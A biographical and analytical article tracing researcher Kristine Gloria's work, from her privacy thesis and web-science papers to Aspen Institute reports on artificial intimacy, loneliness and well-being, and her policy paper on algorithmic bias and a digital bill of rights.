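# Kristine Gloria: from privacy research to the Aspen Institute and youth technology

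## Doctoral work and early posts in privacy research

Kristine Gloria is an American researcher and programme director who works on how digital technology affects the people who use it. She completed her doctoral thesis in cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, in Troy, New York, in December 2016. Her early posts in privacy research were fellowships at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Startup Policy Lab, and a research position at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She then joined the Aspen Institute, where she became director of artificial intelligence. She left to become head of data at Blue Fever, a company with a chatbot for emotional reflection, and later joined Young Futures, an organisation concerned with how young people fare in a digital age. Wellesley College's *Kristine Gloria*, a biography from her time at Young Futures, describes her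 as "a recovering academic".

### Web science and individual control

Gloria's degree was in cognitive science, but most of the papers she published while earning it belong to web science, the study of the World Wide Web as both a technical and a social system. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, and four other researchers made the case for such a field in the journal *Science* in 2006. One of them, James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer, later wrote six papers with Gloria. Web scientists want engineers, who can chart how pages link, to work on the same problems as sociologists, who can ask why people post what they do. They reason that a site's design changes how people behave there, and that this behaviour changes what the site's owners build.

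The usual idea of how people protect their privacy online leaves most of the work to the individual. A person comes to a service with expectations about where her information will go, compares them with the company's published terms, and then accepts the terms, refuses them or changes a setting. If the company later does something she had no reason to expect, she has a grievance that a court or regulator may recognise. This idea is attractive because people differ in what they mind disclosing, and it lets each of them choose without an official deciding for everybody.

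The comparison is the weak point because terms are long, data passes to firms the user has never heard of, and default settings influence the choice before anyone makes it. Extra controls can even encourage people to share more, because having them feels safe. In the year of Gloria's thesis, Kenneally criticized the legal version of the idea, the "reasonable expectation of privacy", in *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy Indicators*. She argued that its standard definition ignores the threats that came with the internet, so the protections based on it are inconsistent and ad hoc.

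### *Imprudence of reason*

Gloria's own critique started from the fact that the amount of personal data online kept growing even though hackers had broken into the health insurer Anthem and the retailer Home Depot, and governments had carried out unauthorised surveillance. In *Imprudence of reason*, Gloria (2016) first reviewed what she called privacy's "framing problem". She contended that the usual framing "places too much confidence on the notion of expectations and individualized control". Someone could accept this claim and still want consent forms and privacy settings, because her objection is to relying on them too heavily.

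She then explored the point in a qualitative study that combined an online survey with semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can also follow up on the answers. Only the abstract of the thesis is openly available. It describes the study's design and Gloria's conclusions but contains no sample sizes, questions or individual findings, so readers can't judge how much evidence supports the conclusions.

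The main conclusion was a "two-mode consumer model". Gloria called the modes "blind faith" and "survivalists" but did not define them in the abstract. The following interpretation and example, which are not from the thesis, illustrate what the names might mean. A weather app asks users to accept its terms and share their location and contacts. A user in the blind-faith mode accepts without reading, assuming that the company, the law or someone else has made sure nothing bad will follow. A survivalist, who assumes no one has done so, may also accept because she wants the forecast, but she enters her town by hand, doesn't share her contacts and signs up with an email address she uses for nothing else.

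One user accepted the terms without looking at them and the other accepted without believing them, but the company sees two acceptances. Under the individual-control account, both users weighed the terms against their expectations and agreed, which neither did. If the modes are real, tapping "accept" is poor evidence of what anyone expects.

Resignation is an obvious candidate for a third mode. Nora Draper, a privacy scholar interviewed on the University of Sydney's internet policy site, points out that when privacy becomes nearly impossible to navigate, people may come to accept practices they dislike as inevitable. Such users neither trust the company nor take precautions. Gloria may have counted them among the survivalists or found few of them; this is unclear from the abstract.

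Gloria moved on from the two modes to other interpretations of privacy, including an extension of "networked privacy", a theory from the social media researcher danah boyd. It holds that privacy depends on groups and contexts, so no individual can control it alone. When the trusting user of the weather app shares her contacts, she hands over the names and numbers of people who never saw the terms, possibly including the careful survivalist, whose own caution can't prevent it. Gloria does not explain in the abstract what her extension added to boyd's theory, but the theory clearly fits her opening criticism, because if other people's choices expose a person's data, a framework that relies on her own choices will protect her badly, however well informed she is. Kenneally also based her alternative on networks, but mathematical ones. She proposed treating information privacy as a "scale-free"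 network, in which a few points have very many connections and most have few, and measuring risk from that structure.

The thesis closes with a discussion of "reflexive practice", which in the social sciences means that researchers examine how their own methods and assumptions shape what they find. Gloria raised it because privacy research may influence public policy. In a made-up example, researchers survey people who mostly say they are very worried about privacy, then observe the same people giving their data away. The researchers report a "privacy paradox", the common name for this gap between stated concern and behaviour, and a legislator concludes that people do not really care. But the researchers assumed that worried people have some way to act on their worry. Under a different assumption, the same answers would describe people who care about privacy but have no way to protect it.

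Combining interviews with a survey is a sound way to arrive at new categories such as the two modes. Interviews show how people explain their own behaviour, including explanations the researcher had not thought of, and a survey can show whether an attitude turns up in more than a handful of conversations. But the survey can show how common each mode is in the population only if its sample was representative, and nothing in the abstract suggests that it was. People's reports of what they do with app permissions are also an unreliable guide to what they actually do. Gloria called the model "proposed", which is about right, because she derived it from her findings and they cannot also serve as a test of it. A test would need new people and, ideally, a record of their behaviour over time. It would also have to establish whether a mode belongs to a person or to a situation, since someone might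 trust her bank blindly and distrust every social network.

### Papers with Hendler's group

Gloria had been publishing for several years before the thesis, and some of its doubts appear in that earlier work. Her academic papers are under the name Marie Joan Kristine Gloria. The entry *Marie Joan Kristine Gloria* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists ten items from 2013 to 2018: the thesis and nine papers. Hendler co-wrote six of the papers, and Dominic DiFranzo, a colleague in the same laboratory, co-wrote seven. Gloria is first author on three. The others are better evidence of the group's views than of her own.

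The laboratory was the Tetherless World Constellation, a Rensselaer group that works on the Semantic Web, the effort to label online information so that software can interpret it. Gloria was the contact for one of its projects. The group's *Social Practices* presents the project as an attempt to work out "what exactly is the privacy problem?" after lawyers, psychologists, economists and security researchers had each given separate answers. The team mined social network data and used software to judge whether texts were positive or negative, a method called sentiment analysis. Alongside the results they recorded their own decisions, such as why they had picked certain keywords or dates, in an early, small-scale form of the reflexive practice of the thesis. They wanted to get away from "flat, single-dimensional readings of data".

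A 2013 paper with Gloria as first author extended the same concern to web science as a whole. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *The performativity of data*, work in the field was often "more multi-disciplinary than interdisciplinary", meaning that the disciplines worked alongside one another without changing each other. Gloria, DiFranzo and their co-authors tried to combine them by analyzing the Semantic Web's technology using the ideas of the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described social life as a performance for an audience.

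Other papers were about building things. *The Web Observatory Extension*, which Gloria wrote with DiFranzo, Erickson and other colleagues, addressed the difficulty web scientists had in 2014 finding one another's data. A "web observatory" is a platform where researchers collect and share data about the Web, along with tools for studying it. The many observatories were unconnected, and the one central list of them had a proper place only for datasets. At a workshop in Boston in October 2013, researchers agreed to try schema.org, a shared vocabulary supported by the big search companies. A site's owner uses it to add hidden labels to a page, so that a search engine can recognize, for example, that the page describes a dataset and who made it. The Rensselaer team drafted four new labels, for observatories, projects, datasets and tools, and gave each the properties it needed. The dataset label,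 for example, included a field for whether access was open or closed.

DiFranzo and colleagues labelled their own portal this way and checked it with tools from Google and the Russian search company Yandex. Both read the labels correctly, which showed that the code was well formed. The team wanted to describe observatories, connect them and help researchers discover tools and data. It could assess only the first goal, and only on its own portal, because the other two depended on other laboratories adopting the labels. The team acknowledged this and called the work a "first-step".

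A companion paper from the same conference, with Gloria as first author, shows her own interests more clearly. *Legal and Ethical Considerations* (Gloria, Erickson et al., 2014) proposed an observatory for health data and asked what its builders should settle before they collected anything. It cited a survey in which 59% of American adults had looked for health information online in the past year, while other studies found patients reluctant to share their own. Its example was an observatory for breast cancer research that gathers tweets and forum posts. The builders would have to check the law, the forum's written privacy rules, and whether collecting the posts would break the community's "unwritten" practices. The paper compared this to an anthropologist's effort to understand a community without disturbing it.

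The rest of the checklist covers collecting and releasing data. When collecting it, builders should ask whether a post carries a username, whether the observatory can keep people anonymous, and where each dataset came from. When releasing it, they should ask whether republishing breaks any law, whether all identifying details have been removed, and what their university does when a government asks for information. Gloria and her colleagues also recommended software that attaches rules to data and checks each use against them, but they held that privacy issues are "too complex to be resolved by technology alone". The question about unwritten practices also goes beyond individual consent. A patient who posts in a support forum has, in a narrow sense, made her words public, but the other members may still feel betrayed if an outsider copies the whole discussion into a database. So two years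 before her thesis, Gloria was already treating privacy as something that groups have. The paper only proposes the checklist and reports no trial of it on a working observatory.

The following year, Gloria described some of her fieldwork in *Linked Ethnographic Data*, written with DiFranzo and Hendler. The paper draws on interviews from an anti-surveillance rally in Washington, D.C., in the autumn of 2013, the early stage of a long-term study of how individuals understand and practise privacy. The interviewer approached people at random and asked open questions about why they had come, how they had heard of the event and how much they knew about the issues. The paper notes that those who agreed to talk had selected themselves. The location also affected who was interviewed, since people who travel to a protest against surveillance care about privacy more than most. The paper does not report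 what the interviewees said or state whether the interviews fed into Gloria's thesis, though the subject is the same.

The paper describes a way of storing such material. The team recorded the interviews on a phone, transcribed them and marked passages by theme. They then converted everything into linked data, a format in which each item has its own web address and can point to others. A second researcher could attach a different transcription or interpretation to the same stretch of audio, and both would remain on record. Someone could also link a passage to a tweet from the same rally. This was useful for a researcher who wanted colleagues to examine their own methods, because it kept the act of interpretation visible. But the system was hard to use, and DiFranzo and colleagues admitted that it had worked only because they knew the technology well. They also left open how to keep interviewees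 anonymous once others could share and link the files.

*Security and Privacy of Performing Data Analytics in the Cloud*, from the same year, deals with companies that store and analyse data on rented computers. Rastogi, Gloria and Hendler (2015) argued in it that "technology, policy, and sound management" can protect the data only in combination. (The paper appeared in the *Journal of Information Policy* in March 2015; dblp gives 2017, when it was posted again as a preprint.) A case from a separate overview, *Privacy by design in big data* (2015), illustrates this. Cloud systems save money by automatically moving data that nobody has used for a while to cheaper storage. Health records that a hospital keeps for research can end up in storage with weaker security this way. A policy protecting the records may well exist, but nobody has made the software follow it. The overview's solution is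 to have the system enforce the policy automatically. This is an example of privacy by design, which means building privacy protection into a product from the start instead of adding it later.

By 2017 her published work had moved beyond privacy. She and DiFranzo wrote "Filter bubbles and fake news", a four-page article in *XRDS*, a magazine for computing students. A person is in a filter bubble when software has learned their tastes and shows them only views they agree with. Critics have since objected that the term lacks a clear definition and that the evidence for it is largely anecdotal. Her last paper listed in dblp, written with Hendler, DiFranzo and two others in 2018, is about how trust spreads in a virtual world.

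### Berkeley, San Francisco and MIT

Gloria was also a privacy research fellow at the Startup Policy Lab and held a fellowship at Berkeley's Center for Technology, Society and Policy. Revista IDEES's *Kristine Gloria*, a biography from her Aspen years, is the fullest account of these posts, but it gives no dates for them and calls the Berkeley centre the Center for Society, Technology and Policy. She worked on privacy by design and "municipal drone policymaking with the city of San Francisco", though the biography does not make clear which fellowship covered which subject.

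Individual control is hard to apply to city drones because people on the pavement cannot accept terms or change a setting before one passes overhead. Any protection has to come from rules the city makes beforehand about when its departments may fly drones and what they may record or keep. San Francisco now has such rules in its Council on Information Technology's *Unmanned Aircraft System (Drone Technology) Policy* (2019), which the council amended in June 2026. The policy commits the city to seeking the benefits of drones while "minimizing potential harms to privacy, safety, and community trust". It does not mention Gloria, and no public source shows whether her work influenced the text.

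At MIT she worked with the Internet Policy Research Initiative, where, according to Revista IDEES, she studied the methods that specialists in usability and human-computer interaction use to design privacy-preserving technologies. This is close to the last step of her thesis, with designers in place of privacy researchers. A designer who tests whether users can find a privacy setting has already decided that a setting is the remedy, and cannot learn from the test that a different remedy was needed. The earlier biography gives her title as "visiting researcher", while Wellesley College calls her a "former fellow" and the Initiative an "Institute". Both presumably refer to the same post. None of her papers in dblp is about drones or designers' methods, so the biographies are almost the only evidence for this part of her career.

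## Aspen Institute reports on AI, loneliness and human relationships

Gloria's years at the Aspen Institute are much better documented. The institute is an American non-profit organisation that brings together people from business, government and universities to discuss public questions. She worked in Aspen Digital, its programme on technology and media. Vivian Schiller, a former chief executive of the broadcaster NPR, became Aspen Digital's executive director in January 2020. According to Aspen Digital's page *Vivian Schiller*, the programme helps policymakers, companies, civic organisations and the public to be "responsible stewards" of technology and media.

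Gloria's main projects at Aspen followed much the same routine. The institute found a funder or partner, invited experts to closed meetings and then published an account of their discussions. The rapporteur who writes such an account chooses what to include and writes the passages that join the quotations, but the opinions are the speakers', including some she doesn't share. Gloria's signed articles are a better guide to what she thinks.

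A spring 2020 biography in Revista IDEES lists Gloria as associate director of the Emerging Technologies Initiative. *Changemakers*, All Tech Is Human's series of interviews with people in responsible technology, describes her as leading the "Emergent and Intelligent Technologies Initiative", presumably the same initiative. Her interview was about the future of the web and what people were learning from social distancing about their relationship with technology. She was still associate director in October 2020, but by 1 June 2021 she was signing as Director of Artificial Intelligence. The listing for an October 2021 panel, *Connection Through the Lens of Technology*, also gives her that title.

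### *Artificial Intimacy*

In January 2020 Aspen invited 25 people to Santa Barbara, California, for two days of discussion about "artificial intimacy", its term for emotional relationships between people and machines that simulate feeling. The participants never settled on a final definition of the term. The meeting was the institute's fourth annual roundtable on AI, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the series. David Bollier had written the three earlier reports, and Gloria was the rapporteur for this one. Her report, *Artificial Intimacy*, came out in April.

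The report begins with empathy, which psychologists divide into two kinds. Cognitive empathy is the ability to recognise what someone else feels, and affective empathy is the ability to share it. When a colleague wins a promotion, cognitive empathy lets you see that she is excited, while affective empathy makes you excited too. Software that reads faces and voices can have something like cognitive empathy without feeling anything.

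Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, thought empathy meant more than either kind. In her view, it starts with realising that you don't know how another person feels, and asking. It draws on experiences no machine has had, such as growing older or being hungry, frightened or alone. The person offering it also changes, learning patience and a more demanding kind of attention. She argued that computers could already appear to have emotions and would probably appear empathetic next.

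Two designers then described how they had made machines that people accept. In 1993, after trying several other kinds of robot, Takanori Shibata introduced PARO, a fluffy robotic baby seal that squeaks and tilts its head. He drew on research into therapy with live animals and wanted a robot that could also be used in intensive care wards and with patients who have allergies. He avoided a human shape because people expect a human-looking robot to do what humans do, which is very hard to build. The US Food and Drug Administration classes PARO as a medical device. Gloria repeats the claim that it eases depression, anxiety and pain but cites no studies.

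Tom Gruber, who co-founded Siri and led its design, rejected giving Siri a face from the start. He thought a face would be a distraction and might fall into the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a machine that looks almost human. His team wanted Siri to seem to come from somewhere else, so that it could be ignorant of things without losing credibility.

Some participants concluded from these cases that careful design was the answer. Michael Chui of the McKinsey Global Institute suggested rules that would have a machine tell its user that it doesn't really understand her, but that she is free to play with it. Turkle doubted that this would be enough. She had watched an older woman, whose child had recently died, talking to a PARO. The seal did very little, but the woman decided that it was sad for her and began to comfort it. Turkle says the machine pushes our "Darwinian buttons",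 meaning that it triggers a deep human tendency to grow attached to anything that seems sociable. She argued that people will project a person onto such a machine whether or not it was built to look like one.

The story is a good answer to Chui, because someone can know that a seal is a robot and still comfort it. It is weaker evidence that form doesn't matter, since Shibata had tried several prototypes to find a form people would like. A machine with no face or body would be a fairer test. Siri has neither, but Gruber was talking about getting people to use it, which is very different from comforting it. Many people, including teenagers, now use text chatbots as companions, and this supports Turkle's point better than anything at the roundtable did. She feared that people would start to use machines in place of one another, and one conversation can't show that harm.

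De Kai Wu, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, rejected the contrast between people and machines that Turkle relied on. "Every single one of you, is an AI," he told the room. Machines could already recognise emotions from faces, voices and word choice, he said, and could simulate creativity and sympathy, so these abilities no longer set humans apart. He argued that the real difference between agents was intentionality, roughly what each agent is trying to do, and that this question applied to people as much as to robots. Songyee Yoon, chief executive of the games company NCSOFT, agreed that machines could understand people extremely well, but worried that they would have "immense cognitive empathy" without the moral standards people usually expect to come with it.

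Tobias Rees of the Berggruen Institute thought the mistake came from an old European scheme that gives intelligence to humans, instinct to animals and only mechanism to machines. He preferred to say that every living thing has an intelligence suited to its own existence, and to place AI among them. Companies might then build a "companion species" that could help with health or old age. He and his team were working with Sony in Hong Kong on a "Daoist AI", a three-year attempt to ground a machine in relationships instead of intelligence. Yukie Nagai of the University of Tokyo offered some support from art, noting that a mother and infant in traditional Japanese pictures sit side by side, looking at the same thing, while in Western pictures they often face each other. This is thin evidence for a difference between whole civilisations. Gloria left it open whether AI needs Eastern philosophy,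 some other tradition or neither.

If De Kai and Rees are right, it becomes hard to say what is pretend about a machine's "pretend-empathy". But Turkle's point about the person who offers empathy doesn't depend on where anyone draws the boundary. A companion that always understands and has no needs of its own gives its user little practice in finding out what other people need. Turkle's own story complicates her point, because the woman in it was the one giving comfort.

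### Loyalty and measurement

When the discussion turned to the companies behind the machines, Marc Rotenberg, who ran the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that devices collect sensitive data almost in proportion to how intimate users are with them. Companion products combine a company's relationship with its customers, which he thought US law handles well, with something like an intimate relationship between private people, which he thought it handles badly.

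Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab used the example of *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with his operating system. She thought he would have paid if the company had demanded $10,000 a month to keep the software running.

Richard Whitt, president of the GLIA Foundation and a former public policy director at Google, proposed that such companies should be fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has power over someone who must trust them. Courts have long required fiduciaries to act competently (the duty of care) and to put the client's interests first (the duty of loyalty). In Darling's example, an ordinary contract might well let the company raise its price with proper notice, but a duty of loyalty would forbid it from basing the price on how attached the man had become. However, the company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, who would benefit from the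 $10,000. Whitt raised a version of this problem when he asked whether an AI could truly serve its user unless the business behind it changed too.

Lucas Dixon, a scientist at Google Research, wanted to judge systems by whether they supported people's autonomy and judgement. He didn't know how to tell whether talking to a machine was helping someone develop empathy or holding them back, and nobody had a good answer. For example, two people might each spend an hour every evening with the same app. One uses it to rehearse an apology and makes the apology the next day, while the other gradually stops seeing his friends. Their usage figures and satisfaction ratings could be identical. Gruber mentioned a commercial training system that its makers judge by how well the person and the software perform together, but that works because the training has a score, and there is no such score for empathy.

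### Gloria's article on the pandemic

A few weeks later, on 6 May 2020, the Catalan magazine *Revista IDEES* published an essay of Gloria's own, *Artificial Intelligence for Pandemics*, with a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect Aspen's views. Araya Peralta, whose name appears beside hers, seems to have been the illustrator. Gloria opened by asking how AI could help us "be our better selves, collectively". Gruber had used almost exactly those words at the Santa Barbara roundtable, so she clearly took up this idea from the discussion there.

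She was cautious about AI, which had not produced a vaccine or repaired supply chains, and people were being asked to trade their privacy for the common good by using contact-tracing apps. She also thought that the hundreds of ethical guidelines for AI missed the basic distinction between a trusted system and a trustworthy one. A company may count its users and conclude that people trust it, but someone who dislikes how Uber handles her data will still use it where there is no other ride-hailing service.

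She asked whether governments would be able to give up pandemic surveillance once it had worked. She wanted consumers to have more power and mentioned personal data stores, in which people keep their own data and decide who may use it. This seems slightly inconsistent with her earlier complaint that privacy thinking relied too heavily on individual control. The two views are compatible if she meant changing who holds the data rather than adding more settings, but she didn't say so.

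The essay ends with a discussion of social connection. More than a month into lockdown, Gloria accepted that people could feel connected through virtual happy hours and online raves, but she wondered whether this could last. She placed people's interactions with machines on a spectrum from following spoken GPS directions to unloading their feelings onto Alexa or PARO. She also mentioned signs of a link between social media and rising depression and anxiety among teenagers, and called for urgent research without claiming to know the cause. She wrote that she was "cautiously optimistic".

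### The loneliness meetings with Facebook

That summer Aspen Digital held three closed sessions and a public panel on the subject with Facebook, which had a large stake in the answer. In Aspen Digital's recording of the panel, Schiller says the two organisations designed and hosted the meetings together. She described Facebook's team on loneliness and well-being as "kindred spirits". A report, *Lessons in Loneliness*, followed in the autumn. In its summary of the report, *The Future of Social Connection, Loneliness, and Technology*, Aspen credited no author and described Facebook as its partner without mentioning money. The findings are therefore Aspen's, and there is no good reason to attribute them to Gloria.

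The most surprising finding was the lack of strong evidence for a worldwide rise in loneliness during the pandemic. Aspen added that some people, such as younger adults and those living alone, had been more likely to feel lonely both before and during the pandemic. Robin Hewings of the UK's Campaign to End Loneliness had told the August panel about a large British study. The slides from his talk, Hewings (2020), *Virtually Alone*, summarise the study's finding that loneliness got worse for people already at risk and eased for the others. He explained that some of those whose loneliness eased had been able to spend more time with their children.

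American researchers were more inclined to see a rise. *Loneliness in America*, a report from Harvard's Making Caring Common project, states in its subtitle that the pandemic "deepened an epidemic of loneliness". It used an online survey of about 950 people in October 2020, which the researchers called preliminary, and a single survey has to rely on people's memories of how lonely they used to be. The Harvard Graduate School of Education later reported a similar view from Vivek Murthy, the former US surgeon general, who said that many people had grown lonelier but that about half of American adults had reported loneliness before the outbreak.

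Studies that measured loneliness both before and during the pandemic provide a better test. Later reviews that pooled such studies found a small average increase, so Aspen's finding is now out of date, though it was a reasonable account of the evidence in autumn 2020.

Aspen also reported that loneliness has social and political causes as well as personal ones, and asked "Whose loneliness matters?" At the public panel, Schiller said that Brittney Cooper, a professor at Rutgers University, had made a similar argument in the earlier discussions, that the conditions that cause loneliness are worse in some communities than in others. Aspen wanted technology companies to think about power when they design products for lonely people, because the comments that keep one user company can be used to bully another.

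The remaining finding was that researchers had little evidence about whether social media causes loneliness, and needed more money and better data to find out. This suited Facebook, since it is hard to blame a company for a harm that hasn't been demonstrated, but the finding may still have been correct. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, later supported a follow-up, the Aspen Institute's *Loneliness in India*, based on discussions Aspen hosted with the Ananta Centre. The report found that people in India have traditionally seen loneliness both as a luxury and as a necessary part of life.

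### The Virtually Human Working Group

Gloria's next project was about how constant contact with technology affects people's relationships over time. In *Announcing Aspen Digital's Virtually Human Working Group*, Gloria (2021) introduced a group of 24 people from industry, research and civil society. Pivotal Ventures, the investment company that Melinda French Gates founded, provided the funding. The members were to establish what researchers did and did not know about technology's effect on human connection, examine how researchers measured it, agree on a common language and collect the best methods in one place.

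They met online every quarter. The resulting article, Aspen Digital's *Improving the Human Condition in a Digital World*, has no byline on Aspen's site, but Giving Compass, a website for donors, names Gloria as the author. Many of its quotations are anonymous, so it is harder than in *Artificial Intimacy* to tell who held which view.

The members struggled to find a common language because they could not agree on what well-being is. One called its "ambiguous definition" harmful because people tend to treat well-being as fixed, when it changes with health, surroundings and politics. Richard Davidson, who directs the Center for Healthy Minds at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that it depends on particular brain circuits that training can alter, and suggested looking at awareness, connection, insight and purpose. Others wanted to study relationships instead of individuals. Jinjoo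 Han and Andrew Nalani of New York University told them that people who practise being curious about others are more likely to show empathy. The discussion kept returning to the same points, and some members concluded that well-being is too broad a concept to help isolate the effects of a particular technology.

Without a definition, they did not know what they were measuring. Some worried that any number would oversimplify something with many sides, and one said that metrics were "meaningless" until people had decided who would use them and for what. They preferred to combine long-running statistical studies with participants' diaries. They also wanted faster results, because products change before researchers finish studying them.

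The argument over metrics soon turned to profit. One member asked whether the pure pursuit of profit was still the best way to develop technology, or whether companies needed new incentives to improve people's lives. Another thought that capitalism was only part of the problem and that companies also lacked the imagination to decide against releasing a product. If incentives are to blame, a better measure of well-being will change little until companies' profits or legal obligations depend on it, whereas a company that only lacks imagination might act on the measure straight away.

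The members agreed more easily on design proposals. They favoured involving intended users in the design process. Meryl Alper of Northeastern University supported this with her research, in which autistic young people were using online tools to take part in social life even though nobody had designed the tools with them in mind. The clinical psychologist Miriam Kirmayer stressed the quality of adult friendships over how often friends are in touch, and pointed out that a "follower" need not be someone you follow back. The group therefore wanted platforms to make worthwhile contact less tiring, since real conversation takes more effort than scrolling. It also suggested giving users more control through privacy settings. Members disagreed about data collection. One said companies should collect data only if it benefits users and users control it, while others feared losing uses such as more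 personalised medical diagnosis.

When she announced the group, Gloria wrote that simply dividing life into online and offline realms seemed to her "ill-suited to the reality we are actually experiencing". For example, if two friends quarrel in a group chat at night and make up over lunch the next day, a researcher who records only their screen time will miss the reconciliation. Gloria had long been interested in how a medium shapes what people say to each other. She called communication a "performative expression" of how we see ourselves and others, which recalls her 2013 paper on Goffman.

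She developed the idea in "Welcome to the Human Experience", a post on Aspen Digital's site that the Aspen Institute's *Human-Centered Technology* page lists under her name and dates to 18 October 2021. She hypothesized that people lack the words to describe their relationship with technology and so fall back on "online" and "offline". She proposed the term "HX", for human experience, modeled on "UX", the industry's abbreviation for user experience. She hoped it would connect people already working on ethics, well-being and responsible technology. A shared term may help them find one another, but vocabulary was not the working group's only problem, because its members also disagreed about what companies should be for.

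Gloria named Turkle first among the thinkers who inspired her, but the two differ on this point. At the roundtable, Turkle warned against letting what we do with screens replace what we need from each other. That warning makes sense only if using a screen and being in someone's company are different things. Gloria could answer that a video call with a friend is both, but that answer works less well for PARO because there is no person at the other end.

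## The Aspen paper on algorithmic bias and its seven digital rights

Three months before she proposed "HX", Gloria published *Power & Progress in Algorithmic Bias* (2021), a policy paper on algorithmic bias, or systematic unfairness to some groups in an automated system's results. The institute's site lists her and Aspen Digital as authors, while FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in finance, names only her. The paper is therefore better evidence of her own thinking than the roundtable reports are, although the institute also put its name to it.

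### Bias as a question of power

Gloria's analysis of algorithmic bias started with the people who build automated systems, whereas engineers often treat bias as a fault they can find and repair. She wrote that such bias is at its core "about power", because an automated system puts into code "what knowledge, which values, and whose truth is most valued". She asked who has the authority to decide what counts as knowledge, and whose story the system leaves out.

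Suppose a company sells software that marks school essays. The company has to choose which teachers' marks the software will imitate, and if those teachers mark down a regional dialect, the software will too. Making the imitation more exact wouldn't help pupils who write in the dialect. Somebody would have to challenge the choice of teachers, which the pupils are unable to do.

If Gloria is right, technical fixes can't be enough, because they leave the same people choosing the system's goals. Engineering can still be useful. Aspen Digital's accompanying post, *Forecasting a Different Future for Digital Rights* (2021), counted technical solutions, alongside regulation, among the attempts to reduce the harm.

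The paper came out of the Data Stewardship for Good project. Gloria's team reviewed existing research, interviewed scholars and other experts at length, and brought together people from several sectors to discuss the findings and possible remedies. The team wanted to put "the needs of the most vulnerable people" at the centre. Although the project was concerned with whose knowledge counts, Aspen Digital does not say how many of the people consulted came from the low-income and historically excluded communities the team had in mind.

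Funding for the paper came through the Global Inclusive Growth Partnership, a collaboration between the Aspen Institute and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. Mastercard handles huge amounts of payment data, so it had an interest in how Aspen described the duties of companies that hold personal data. The proposals don't seem especially lenient toward such companies, since one would limit what data they may collect.

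### The hospital algorithm

The post's example is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) that the software underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Many hospitals run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so a hospital wants to find the patients who need them most. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including her diagnoses, medicines and costs but not her race, to predict what her care would cost the next year. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of medical need. It automatically identified patients in roughly the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling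 their patients who scored lower but above the 55th percentile.

Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but a bill records only the care someone received, and some people receive less than they need. Even insured patients may have no transport to the clinic or be unable to leave work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients. The software predicted these lower costs correctly, but the hospital wrongly took them to mean that Black patients needed less help.

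The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. At the cutoff score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

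A test of the software's accuracy would have missed all this, because it predicted costs about equally well for both races. The problem was its makers' choice to predict costs. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new version to predict total costs, 14.1% of the patients in its highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when they trained a version to predict active chronic conditions.

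The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This technical correction was very successful. The researchers concluded that such biases "are fixable", which is hard to reconcile with any claim that only a change in who holds power will help. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, reports that the tool AEquity could identify the less biased target from the records of only 1,024 patients.

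A weaker version of Gloria's argument still holds. Choosing cost as the target was a judgement about what counts as need, and the patients had no part in it. Outsiders found the consequences only because they had unusual access to the data, and the manufacturer was free to ignore their findings. The new target also does nothing about the care that Black patients had already missed. In other cases, a better target may not exist. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, doubted that a more accurate crime-prediction model would settle most of the ethical objections to using one in policing.

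### The seven rights

Aspen's proposed remedy fits on one page. In the Aspen Institute's *Digital Bill of Rights In Support of Impacted Communities*, the main duties fall on the organisations that gather and sell personal data. They should keep it secure, use it fairly and deal with any inequities. In plain words, the people affected should have the right to:

1. clear information that they can find and understand;
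2. products and services designed to include them and to avoid "inappropriate bias";
3. freedom from automated decisions that could change their lives, in matters of money, work, health or education;
4. an easy way to correct wrong or incomplete information that automated systems use to build a profile of them;
5. privacy, with companies collecting only the data they need to provide what the person asked for;
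6. knowledge of when and how an organisation gathers and uses their data;
7. some influence over audits of algorithms and over impact assessments, which are studies of whom a system might harm.

The page has no definitions. It lists what organisations "should recognize and act on", but provides for no regulator to hear complaints and no penalty for a company that does nothing.

### A refused loan

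A cleaner might apply online for a $6,000 loan to replace her van and get a rejection from the lender's software within seconds. The software might have rejected her partly because a file bought from a data broker lists a debt as unpaid when she cleared it two years ago.

She first needs information, because she can't correct a file she has never heard of. The lender would have to tell her that it had used software, where it got the file and what counted against her. But the right to clear information doesn't specify what the information must be about. On a narrow reading, a lender could comply by publishing a readable page on how it uses data. On a broader reading, it would have to explain her refusal, but "poor credit history" would help her much less than "we would have approved you without the unpaid debt". American law already requires more than the narrow reading, since lenders must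 give refused applicants their main reasons or tell them that they can ask for them.

The right to correction would require the lender to accept her proof and change its record without making her fight for it. The text does not specify whether the lender must then reconsider the application, how quickly it must do so, or who corrects the broker's copy, which the next lender may buy with the same mistake in it.

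She is worse off if the file is accurate. Perhaps the software marked her down because many people in her postcode have failed to repay loans. That may be true, in which case she has nothing to correct. The hospital patients would have had the same problem, because the bias did not depend on errors in their bills.

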